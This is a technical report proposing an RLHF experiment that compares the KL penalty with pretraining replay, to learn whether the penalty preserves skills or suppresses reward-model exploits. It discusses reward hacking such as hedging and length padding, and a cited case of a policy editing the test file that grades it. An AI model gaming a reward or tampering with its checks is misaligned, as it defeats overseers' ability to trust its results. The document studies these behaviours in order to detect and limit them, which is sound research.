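# Pretraining replay as a control condition in RLHF: does the KL penalty preserve skills or suppress reward exploits?

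## Pretraining replay, the KL penalty and the two reasons given for the penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well under those predictions. The method has two well-known side effects. The language model can lose skills it had before, and it can learn to raise its score without giving better responses.

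Developers usually add a KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, and they credit it with preventing both inflated scores and the loss of skills. They add pretraining replay, which mixes ordinary text of the kind the model first learned from into the same training, only to prevent the loss of skills. Comparing the penalty with replay as a control condition can therefore show whether the penalty does anything about inflated scores beyond preserving the model's skills.

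### How RLHF trains a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as the most compute-intensive stage. The model picks up grammar, facts and skills such as reading comprehension, but it uses them only to continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a large pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text.

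Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers to about 13,000 prompts.

Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a larger set. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses the contractors would probably prefer.

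In the last stage, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. PPO also limits how much the model gains from any single large update. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

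This final stage is short but can do a surprising amount of damage to the model. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

### A forgotten skill and an overrated style

Suppose we give the policy a passage about a bridge and ask when the bridge opened. After fine-tuning, it correctly answers "1932". Reinforcement learning can then spoil this answer in two different ways.

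The policy may lose the ability to find the date, because few of the training prompts exercise it. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what InstructGPT's users asked for, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Updates that improve brainstorming change the same weights that reading comprehension depends on. The InstructGPT team saw performance fall on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension tests. They used the term "alignment tax" for this loss of general ability from training the model to behave as people want.

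In a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which Wang and colleagues review in their survey, RLHF made small models worse on standard benchmarks but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better on nearly all of them. Those runs used no pretraining replay. An experiment about forgetting therefore needs a model and a training run in which forgetting happens.

In the other failure, the policy can still read the passage and find that the bridge opened in 1932, but it now writes that sources may differ, that several factors could bear on the question, and that the passage would appear to suggest 1932. InstructGPT hedged in a similar way. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the variables involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to contractors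 to reward humility about uncertain claims had led the contractors to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn that preference.

Hedging is useful here because the reward model's score is only a proxy reward, while developers care about the quality it approximates, the true reward. Experimenters can't observe the true reward directly, so they estimate it with fresh human ratings, hidden tests or a stronger reward model that the policy never trains on. According to Lambert, even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful a chatbot is in practice. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time.

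Much of that error is noise, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Consistent bias is worse than noise because the policy can exploit it in every response. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people edited summaries to improve them. When the edits also made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Training a policy on that reward model therefore gives it an incentive to write longer summaries.

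An exploit here is a response that earns high proxy reward without earning true reward. Gaming is the policy's use of exploits, which an experimenter can measure as a rate or as a gap between the two rewards. Summary length shows why both parts of the definition of an exploit are necessary. The policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced how often people preferred them by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the best model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Some of the extra words presumably helped readers, so only those that raise the score without helping anyone count as an exploit.

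With enough training, the two rewards can move in opposite directions. When the same researchers optimized policies more and more strongly against an early version of their reward model, human ratings first rose and then fell, until higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings. This is usually called overoptimization.

### What the penalty and replay do, and why people use them

The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. When the policy (the model being trained) writes a response, the training code compares the probabilities that the two models give each token and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the policy's probability is higher. A coefficient, β, scales the penalty. A policy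 that constantly hedges about plain facts loses a lot of reward if the reference model almost never did so, but only a little if the reference model already hedged often.

In pretraining replay, the policy also trains to predict the next token of documents from the pretraining corpus alongside each reinforcement-learning update. A coefficient, γ, sets the weight of this extra training. Ouyang and colleagues called the combination PPO-ptx. Replay needs no frozen copy of the model and acts on the policy's predictions of ordinary text, whereas the KL penalty uses a frozen copy and acts on the responses that the policy writes to the RLHF prompts.

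Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model" and replay "to fix the performance regressions on public NLP datasets". On this account, the penalty should limit the hedging, and replay should restore the reading comprehension.

Earlier work also tied the penalty mainly to the reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) listed several purposes for the penalty, including keeping the policy's outputs varied and keeping the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from a limited sample of responses, mostly from the starting model, and its scores for very different text are close to guesswork. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives the same two purposes. Variety matters for exploits too, because a policy without the penalty can collapse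 onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

Because their labelers judged only the style of a text, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This purpose is harder to classify, but it is close to an argument about forgetting, because the penalty protects an ability that the reward doesn't measure.

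Later papers make the argument about forgetting explicitly. According to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point can reduce the alignment tax. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is zero, the training objective makes no reference to the original model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible. Some papers give both reasons together, such as *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), which says the penalty is there to "prevent reward hacking and maintain linguistic competence".

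The literature gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The first is retention, which means that the policy keeps the skills it had before reinforcement learning. The second is suppression, which means that exploits become less probable by some means other than keeping skills. The penalty could do both, or one could account for nearly all of its benefit.

### Why varying β alone does not separate them

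Training several policies with different values of β doesn't by itself show whether the KL penalty preserves skills or suppresses reward exploits. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model in every respect that shows up in its responses, so it tends to preserve reading comprehension and to reduce hedging in the same run.

Published results are consistent with this. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares three penalty strengths and finds that a larger one partly reduces forgetting. In *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reward models that favour long answers, a larger β curbs the growth in length, but the policy stays closer to its starting point and wins fewer comparisons. The answers could be shorter because the penalty specifically discourages padding, or equally because the policy has learned less of everything, including good habits.

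Retention could also reduce gaming indirectly. A policy that can still read the passage can earn reward legitimately by giving the right date, while one that has lost the skill can raise its score only through style. If this happens, a larger β would reduce hedging only because it preserved reading comprehension, and the results would look just like suppression. The effect may not be large, but no sweep over β can rule it out.

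β only loosely controls how far a model ends up from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a chosen distance. This makes runs easier to compare, but it doesn't separate the two reasons for the penalty, because researchers have linked both forgetting and overoptimization to that distance. Lambert notes that the usual pattern of overoptimization, in which the reward keeps climbing while real quality peaks and declines, also appears when researchers measure training by this distance instead of by steps. Lambert also reports a very tight correlation between the distance and forgetting in work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal.

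### Replay as a control

The experiment needs a way to preserve skills without affecting reward exploits. There is some precedent for treating forgetting and reward hacking separately. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) changed the reward signal to counter reward hacking and rehearsed selected data to counter forgetting. The control argument applies the same division to the KL penalty.

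Suppose three policies are trained from the same fine-tuned model with the same reward model: one with replay and no KL penalty, one with the KL penalty and no replay, and one with neither. Assume also that replay can affect hedging only by preserving skills. If the replay policy still reads passages well but hedges as much as the policy trained with neither term, preserving those skills is not enough to stop the hedging. If the KL-penalty policy hedges less than the replay policy and retains no more skill, the penalty reduces hedging in some way other than by preserving skills.

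The assumption about replay is the weak point. Pretraining text contains many plain statements of fact, and training on them could make the policy hedge less whether or not any skill was at risk. Lambert discusses replay among the tools for controlling optimization, in a chapter about preventing overoptimization. If replay has this direct effect on hedging, a fall in hedging under replay would be hard to interpret. Persistent hedging would be easier to interpret, because replay would have failed to remove it despite the direct effect.

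No published study appears to run this whole comparison and measure exploits directly. Several run parts of it, for other purposes.

The answer would matter to developers deciding which terms to keep. The KL penalty requires holding a frozen reference model in memory during training, and it discourages useful changes to the policy along with harmful ones. If the penalty only preserves skills, developers could replace it with replay and let the reward change the policy freely, provided that its skills hold up. If the penalty also suppresses reward exploits, the same substitution could produce a model that does well on reading-comprehension tests but hedges in ordinary use, and a developer who checked only the benchmarks might not notice.

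Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues, who trained a model to reason using PPO without a KL penalty in 2025, and Yu and colleagues, who removed the penalty from a similar recipe that year. But Hu and colleagues used rule-based rewards. A policy gains little from hedging when a rule checks its final answer, so their success is weak evidence about training on a learned reward model. The penalty is still common when the reward model is learned. Lambert finds it in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) combines it with a replay-style loss on fine-tuning data.

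The Wasserstein paper also objects to relying on the penalty at all. If the reward model overrates hedging, a policy that must stay near the reference model still maximizes the wrong score, only within a smaller range. The paper favors improving the reward instead. That seems right, but developers have to train on the reward models they have, so they still need to know whether replay could replace the penalty.

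## Theory: what replay and the KL penalty each do to a skill and to an exploit

The KL penalty and pretraining replay are two terms in one training formula. Both are KL divergences, but they have opposite directions, are computed on different text and pull the policy toward different distributions. For a single prompt, the formula implies that the KL penalty makes exploits less probable whether or not any skill is at risk. It also implies that replaying unrelated text has no effect on exploits if the text and the prompt depend on separate weights. In a real language model, the text and the prompt share weights, so only experiments can show how close replay comes to preserving skills and doing nothing else.

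### InstructGPT's combined objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximize a single quantity. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it is

J(φ) = E₁[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) ) ] + γ E₂[ log π(d) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- φ stands for the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is a prompt from the RLHF training set, and y is a response that the policy writes to it.
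- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response, the proxy reward.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, which depends on φ.
- q(y|x) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives the same response. InstructGPT's reference model was the model after supervised fine-tuning.
- d is a document from the pretraining data, and π(d) is the probability that the policy gives its text.
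- E₁ is an average over prompts and the policy's responses to them, and E₂ is an average over pretraining documents.
- β and γ set the strength of the KL penalty and of replay. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO with a KL penalty.

The penalty uses natural logarithms, so it subtracts β × log 10, or about 2.3β, from the reward of a response that the policy makes ten times as likely as the reference model does. If the policy makes a response less likely than the reference model does, that response earns a bonus instead, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never negative.

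### A reverse KL on prompts and a forward KL on documents

The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is an average over samples s from P:

KL(P‖Q) = E[ log P(s) − log Q(s) ]

Swapping P and Q usually changes the answer, because the samples then come from the other distribution.

The KL penalty averages over responses that the policy itself writes, so its average for a given prompt is β times KL(π‖q). Researchers call this the reverse KL. Replay averages over documents that already exist. If p is the distribution of pretraining documents, then

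E₂[ log π(d) ] = E₂[ log p(d) ] − E₂[ log p(d) − log π(d) ] = −H(p) − KL(p‖π)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the pretraining data, which training can't change. The replay term equals −γ KL(p‖π) minus a constant, so maximizing it minimizes the forward KL from the pretraining data to the policy. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the same derivation for supervised fine-tuning. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that if the reward is zero everywhere, training with a forward KL term reduces to maximum-likelihood training on samples from the old policy.

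A forward KL penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to responses that are likely under the reference model, such as "1932" after a passage about the bridge. A reverse KL discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), so it penalizes a policy that starts to hedge where the reference model wouldn't.

The KL penalty covers only responses to RLHF prompts, and replay covers only pretraining documents, so neither term directly measures what the policy does on the text the other covers.

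The KL penalty and replay also anchor the policy to different things, the penalty to a reference model and replay to pretraining data. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero and doesn't push the policy. Replay usually pushes it from the first step, because a fine-tuned model doesn't predict pretraining text perfectly. Replay can therefore teach the policy something new or partly undo the fine-tuning.

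Replay can reduce or increase forgetting, depending on what it anchors the model to. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a hardware description language. Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so they replayed data from another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on this substitute text made the model forget more than fine-tuning without replay, measured by average accuracy on three science and general-knowledge tests. When they instead penalized changes in the model's own predictions on the same text, forgetting almost disappeared. They suggest that next-token training forced the model to learn an entirely new distribution. The two kinds of replay agree on average only when the model itself generated the text. This was supervised training, but the same problem could affect an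 RLHF experiment that uses substitute pretraining data.

We can't predict how much a model will forget from the direction of a KL divergence alone. Lambert describes work in which supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes a forward KL, causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which minimizes a reverse KL. The forward KL in that comparison is to the new task's data, and covering that data can pull probability away from old skills. Replay uses a forward KL to the old data, so the result isn't necessarily evidence against replay.

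Names can also mislead. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), a paper on game-playing programs, uses "reversed" for the direction that language-model researchers call forward. In GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, the usual KL estimate averages to the reverse KL but produces the gradient of the forward KL (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*). Training follows the gradient, so a GRPO experiment with a "KL penalty" may be testing a forward KL to the reference model. InstructGPT added its penalty to the reward, which does give the reverse KL.

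### The best policy under each divergence

To see what each direction does to an exploit, we consider one prompt and assume that training can set the probability of every response separately. We can then drop x from the notation and find the probabilities π(y) that maximize the objective and sum to 1.

With a reverse KL, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / q(y) )

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

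r(y) − β log( π(y) / q(y) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting everything that is the same for all responses into one constant, Z, gives

π(y) = q(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

So the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster.

With a forward KL to the same reference probabilities, the objective is

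Σ π(y) r(y) − γ Σ q(y) log( q(y) / π(y) )

The same procedure, this time with a multiplier μ, gives

r(y) + γ q(y)/π(y) − μ = 0, and so π(y) = γ q(y) / ( μ − r(y) )

If the reference model gives every response some probability, μ must exceed the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. Only one value of μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. There is usually no simple formula for it, but a computer can find it quickly. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses Newton's method to find the same kind of optimum in game search.

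Zhang and Ba derive both solutions and show how to convert one into the other. The best policy under a forward KL is also the best policy under a reverse KL with a different reward that keeps the ranking of responses but amplifies high scores. This amplification is harmful if the highest-scoring response is an exploit. It is strong when γ is small, because μ then lies just above the top reward and the denominator for that response is close to zero.

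At the optimum under either divergence, responses with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for rewards of 0 or 1, where only the split between correct and incorrect responses changes.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose the prompt is the question about when the bridge opened, and the policy has three possible responses. The good answer gives the year. The mediocre answer says only that the bridge opened between the wars. The exploit is a long string of caveats that the reward model badly overrates. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.300, 0.699 and 0.001, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3. The numbers are invented, and the results below are this report's own calculations from the two formulas, not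 findings from any study.

| Training term | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 53.1% | 45.6% | 1.3% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | 66.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.25 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 90.5% |
| Forward KL on the same prompt, γ = 1 | 15.0% | 23.3% | 61.7% |
| Forward KL on the same prompt, γ = 5 | 34.5% | 65.3% | 0.2% |
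| Replay of unrelated text, no shared weights, any γ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the reference model, the good answer is 300 times as likely as the exploit. The exploit's reward is 2 points higher, so training with the reverse KL penalty multiplies its odds relative to the good answer by exp(2/β). This factor is about 7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 2,981 at β = 0.25. The exploit becomes more likely than the good answer when β falls below about 0.35, where the factor exceeds 300.

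If only the good answer has any true reward, relaxing the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.5 improves the policy, but relaxing it further ruins the policy. The average proxy reward rises throughout, from about 0.6 to 1.0 to 2.8. This is the overoptimization pattern, and it appears here without any loss of skill, because the policy in this calculation can still give the right year.

Under the forward KL, by contrast, μ is barely above 3 at γ = 1, so the good answer gets a probability of about 0.300/2 and the mediocre answer about 0.699/3. Together they get 38%, and the exploit gets the rest. Their combined share grows in proportion to γ until they take nearly all the probability at a γ of about 2.6.

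Under a forward KL, the exploit gets whatever probability is left over, so its rarity in the reference model hardly matters. Suppose the exploit's reference probability is ten times smaller, at 0.0001, and the mediocre answer's is larger by the difference. With γ = 1, the exploit's share under a forward KL is still about 62%. Under a reverse KL with β = 0.5, its share falls from 12% to 1.4%. A reverse KL therefore protects better against strange new behaviour, at least when β is large enough to matter.

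The closed forms in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lead to the same conclusion for rewards of 0 or 1. If Q is the total reference probability of the rewarded responses, a reverse KL multiplies their odds by exp(1/β), while a forward KL with coefficient β gives them a total probability of

( 1 − β + √( (β − 1)² + 4βQ ) ) / 2

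The paper applies these formulas to correct answers, but they apply equally to an exploit that an automatic grader wrongly accepts. With Q = 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.25, the exploit's final probability is about 5% under the reverse KL and 75% under the forward KL.

Forward KL isn't always the weaker constraint, though. In the three-response example, both directions give the exploit a probability of about 90% when the coefficient is 0.25. At 0.1, forward KL still gives the good answer about 1.5%, while reverse KL gives it less than one in a million. Forward KL is better at preserving old responses, even when it fails to suppress new ones. β and γ also affect the policy differently, so comparing them at equal values is not very informative.

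Replay would act as a forward KL on the RLHF prompts if developers sampled the reference model's responses to those prompts and replayed them. Weighted heavily enough, this loss would limit exploits directly, as the result for γ = 5 shows. Ordinary replay uses pretraining documents, which rarely look like RLHF prompts followed by responses. If predicting the documents also shares no parameters with producing the responses, the objective splits into two independent problems. The policy then does best by predicting the documents as well as it can and giving the exploit every time.

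These are the end points of perfect training, and a real run stops much earlier. If the policy produces the exploit only once in a thousand responses, training may take a while to find it. Lambert also describes evidence that reinforcement learning favours high-reward solutions close to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. Training without the penalty may therefore produce a gaming rate well below 100%.

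### Responses that the reference model never gives

The two KL directions differ most when the reference model gives the exploit zero probability. Under a reverse KL, the best policy's probability for the exploit is that zero times an exponential factor, which is still zero for any finite reward. If the policy gave the exploit any probability, the penalty would be infinite. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) calls this property zero-forcing.

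A forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so a response that the reference model never gives adds nothing to the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives the mediocre answer in the example a probability of 0.700 and never gives the exploit. With γ = 1, the exploit still gets 61.7% after training. Here μ equals the exploit's reward, and the exploit gets the probability left over from the other two answers. Above a γ of about 2.6 it gets nothing, but only because the reduction in the penalty on the other answers then makes up for the lost reward.

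The roles reverse for a skill. If the policy stops giving the good answer altogether, the forward KL becomes infinite, because the reference model gives that answer 30% of the time. The reverse KL penalty is only β × log(1/0.7), or about 0.36β, if the policy keeps the other answers in their old proportions. On a single prompt, then, a reverse KL is better at preventing new responses, and a forward KL is better at preserving old ones. This gives some theoretical support to the usual practice of using the penalty to suppress exploits and replay to preserve skills.

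Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so no output is strictly impossible. If the reference model gives an exploit a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a policy that always uses it receives a KL penalty of about 46β. This penalty is large at β = 1 but less than one point of reward at β = 0.02.

### Why shared weights complicate the picture

The conclusion that replaying unrelated text has no effect on the exploit depends on the assumption that the two share no weights. But without shared weights, RLHF wouldn't cause the forgetting that replay is meant to prevent. If weights are shared, replay can also change the policy's responses to RLHF prompts.

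*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) describes two possible effects of overlapping weights. Training on one example can improve the model on another, which is transfer, or make it worse, which is interference. The examples' gradients show which will happen. An example's gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss on that example responds to a small change in that weight. As *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) explains, a training step on either example helps the other if the dot product of their gradients is positive and hurts it if the dot product is negative.

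*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a more detailed formula for a single training step. When the model trains on one input, its log-probabilities on another change by roughly the learning rate times three factors: the error on the training input, a term that converts changes in the network's raw outputs into changes in log-probability, and the empirical neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how far the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. If they share no weights, the kernel and the effect are both zero.

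Some direct evidence supports this kind of prediction. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), the alignment between two tasks' gradients predicted how much a little training on one would immediately reduce the loss on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The test used three classification tasks and measured effects only at the starting weights, so it doesn't show that the prediction holds over a full training run. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

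This influence is symmetric, so replay can't repair the damage that learning an exploit does to a skill without also weakening the exploit. This complicates using replay as a control. For example, if learning to hedge damages reading comprehension, the gradients for raising the probability of hedging and for improving comprehension have a negative dot product, so a replay step that restores comprehension also makes hedging less likely.

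The side effect may be small. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. A short calculation, again not a published result, shows that if replay takes a step just large enough to cancel the forgetting, it also cancels a share of the exploit's gain equal to the square of the cosine. With a cosine of −0.2, replay restores all of the lost skill and removes only 4% of the gain. With a cosine of −0.7, it removes 49%. The calculation holds only for small steps, but it suggests that replay is a clean control when either the exploit and the skill depend on the weights in nearly unrelated ways, or most of the forgetting comes from other updates, such as those that improve brainstorming.

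Replay could also encourage an exploit such as hedging, because some pretraining documents are full of cautious, qualified prose. Which effect is larger depends on the documents, the exploit and the model.

Replay can also improve performance on the task the model is learning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instruction-following data. Mixing web text back into the second stage lowered the loss on the new data by as much as having up to 1.87 times as many examples of it would have. In 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, replay raised web navigation success by 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. Replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the target data.

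None of these experiments used reinforcement learning or measured exploits, but they cast doubt on the idea that replay only preserves old skills. If replay helps a policy learn to answer RLHF prompts well, the policy may rely less on exploits, even if it would have forgotten nothing without replay. Replay might equally help the policy learn to satisfy a flawed reward model faster, including by using exploits.

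Shared weights also let the KL penalty preserve skills that no RLHF prompt exercises. The penalty limits how far the policy's responses move, which can limit changes to weights that reading comprehension also uses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found a correlation between divergence and forgetting. It fits this account because, as Lambert notes, they measured divergence only on the new task's data. But a correlation across training runs doesn't show that adding a penalty would prevent the same amount of forgetting, since two models can give the same responses to every RLHF prompt and still respond differently to other prompts.

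These side effects are probably stronger in some models than in others. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Spanish while penalizing changes in their predictions on text the models had generated. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity, so improving in one language made it worse at the other. In a model with so little spare capacity, replay would probably interfere more with whatever reinforcement learning teaches, whether skills or exploits.

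"Retention only" is therefore an empirical assumption about a particular model, reward and set of replay documents. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* has a similar limit, since its theorems cover a single prompt distribution and it leaves the effects of shared weights to experiments.

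## The experiment: its arms, its measurements and how to read each outcome

The experiment trains one model under four conditions, called arms, using replay alone, the KL penalty alone, both, or neither. It measures skills and exploits in each arm to find out what replay and the KL penalty each do.

### Four arms from one starting model

| Arm | KL penalty | Pretraining replay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | β = 0 | γ = 0 |
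| Replay only | β = 0 | γ > 0 |
| KL only | β > 0 | γ = 0 |
| Both | β > 0 | γ > 0 |

All four arms start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same reward model, prompts and optimizer settings. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking, likewise gives every method the same training budget and optimizer settings. It also uses only models from late 2024, before developers routinely trained chat models with reinforcement learning on automatic graders, because earlier training of this kind could mask or alter the hacking the experiment is meant to produce.

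Identical settings can still favour one arm. When Ouyang and colleagues tried different learning rates on their two smaller models, every PPO run without replay diverged above a rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, while runs with replay were less sensitive to the rate. The four arms therefore need a shared learning rate at which all of them train stably.

The arm with neither the KL penalty nor replay shows how much forgetting and reward exploitation the training causes by itself, although PPO's limit on updates still slows the policy's drift from its starting point. The arm with both shows whether their effects overlap. If replay preserves less additional skill with the penalty than without it, the two partly protect the same skills. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, varied the penalty coefficient β and the replay coefficient γ separately but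 did not measure exploits directly.

### Measuring skills

The skill tests should cover tasks that the starting model can do but that aren't in the RLHF prompts, such as translation or reading comprehension. If the prompts included those tasks, reinforcement learning could restore a lost skill and hide the forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the gain on the trained task alongside the drop on other tasks, which is useful because a policy could show no forgetting simply because it learned nothing.

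Some standard tests are too small to measure forgetting precisely. InstructGPT's set included HellaSwag, with 10,042 questions about how a short scene continues, and a pronoun test with only 104 questions. At 70% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.9 points for HellaSwag and ±9 points for the pronoun test, so the smaller test could miss most of the forgetting we care about.

Gaming can also distort the skill scores. A policy that has learned to hedge may surround "1932" with caveats and lose marks on a reading comprehension test, although it can still find the date. Replay would then seem to have failed to preserve the skill when the real problem was style. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this if the experimenter compares the probabilities the policy assigns to the listed answers, as Ouyang and colleagues did, instead of asking it to write a response. The experimenter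 should also remove test questions from the replay documents, or replay could raise the scores by teaching the answers.

### Measuring gaming

Gaming is harder to measure, because a developer who could recognize every exploit would stop rewarding them. The right way to check true reward depends on the task.

For code, the check can be a set of hidden tests. The policy earns reward for passing the visible tests, and a program that passes those but fails the hidden ones counts as an exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) does this with MBPP, a public set of programming tasks, and the extra tests in its extended version, MBPP+. The two sets share no tests on 313 of the 378 tasks. The paper cites Rajan's audit of two other coding benchmarks, where 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution, so such exploits are easy to find.

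For open-ended writing, a stronger reward model can stand in for human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) labeled pairs of responses with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They trained policies on the proxies and treated the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far a policy had exploited its proxy. To make the two scores comparable, they shifted both to average zero for the starting policy and rescaled them.

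*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a useful diagnostic: how often the proxy and gold models rank two responses from the current policy the same way. If agreement falls during training, the policy is moving towards text that the proxy scores less accurately. But any gold model may share the proxy's mistakes. If both overrate hedging, the gap between them will be small and the hedging will go unnoticed.

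Experimenters can also name an exploit in advance and count how often it occurs. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes an exploit from *Countdown-Code* (2026) in which the policy edits the test file that grades its program. To count hedging, raters who don't know which arm produced each response could mark those that avoid answering a question with a plainly stated answer. Counting gives a rate that is easy to interpret, but it misses exploits that aren't on the list, which matters if a KL penalty stops a listed exploit and the policy finds another.

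Whichever measure they use, experimenters should choose prompts that need one of the skills in the test set, because retaining skills can reduce gaming only by leaving the policy a way to earn reward without gaming. If the prompts used to measure gaming ask for poems and the skill tests cover only translation, persistent gaming provides little evidence about retention.

### Checking that replay preserved the skills

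If replay fails to preserve skills and the policy still games the reward, we learn nothing about the KL penalty, since the policy may be gaming the reward because it lost those skills. We therefore have to check that the replay arm kept its skills before we interpret its gaming rate.

Replay can easily fail this check. Ouyang and colleagues found that with four pretraining examples for each reinforcement-learning episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. They settled on eight, which doubled the training time compared with no replay. Marek and colleagues made a model forget more by replaying substitute data, so a low loss on the replayed text isn't sufficient, and the check has to use the skill tests themselves.

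The experimenter should set the pass mark before training, for example by requiring replay to recover 80% of the skill lost in the arm with neither term. Each important skill should have to meet the mark separately. The InstructGPT team noticed that some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others, so a good average could hide the loss of reading comprehension, the only skill that would let the policy answer the bridge question honestly.

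### What to hold equal between the arms

The arms can have the same number of training steps, the same proxy reward or the same KL distance from the starting model, but generally not all three.

Comparing the arms after equal numbers of training steps is the simplest rule, and it shows what each term does for a given amount of training. But the KL penalty slows training and limits how much the policy can learn, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A policy trained with the penalty may therefore game the reward less only because it is at an earlier stage of learning. Replay can slow reward learning too. Adam, the optimizer used for InstructGPT, scales each update by the recent size of the combined gradients, so a large replay gradient reduces the reward gradient's contribution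 to each step.

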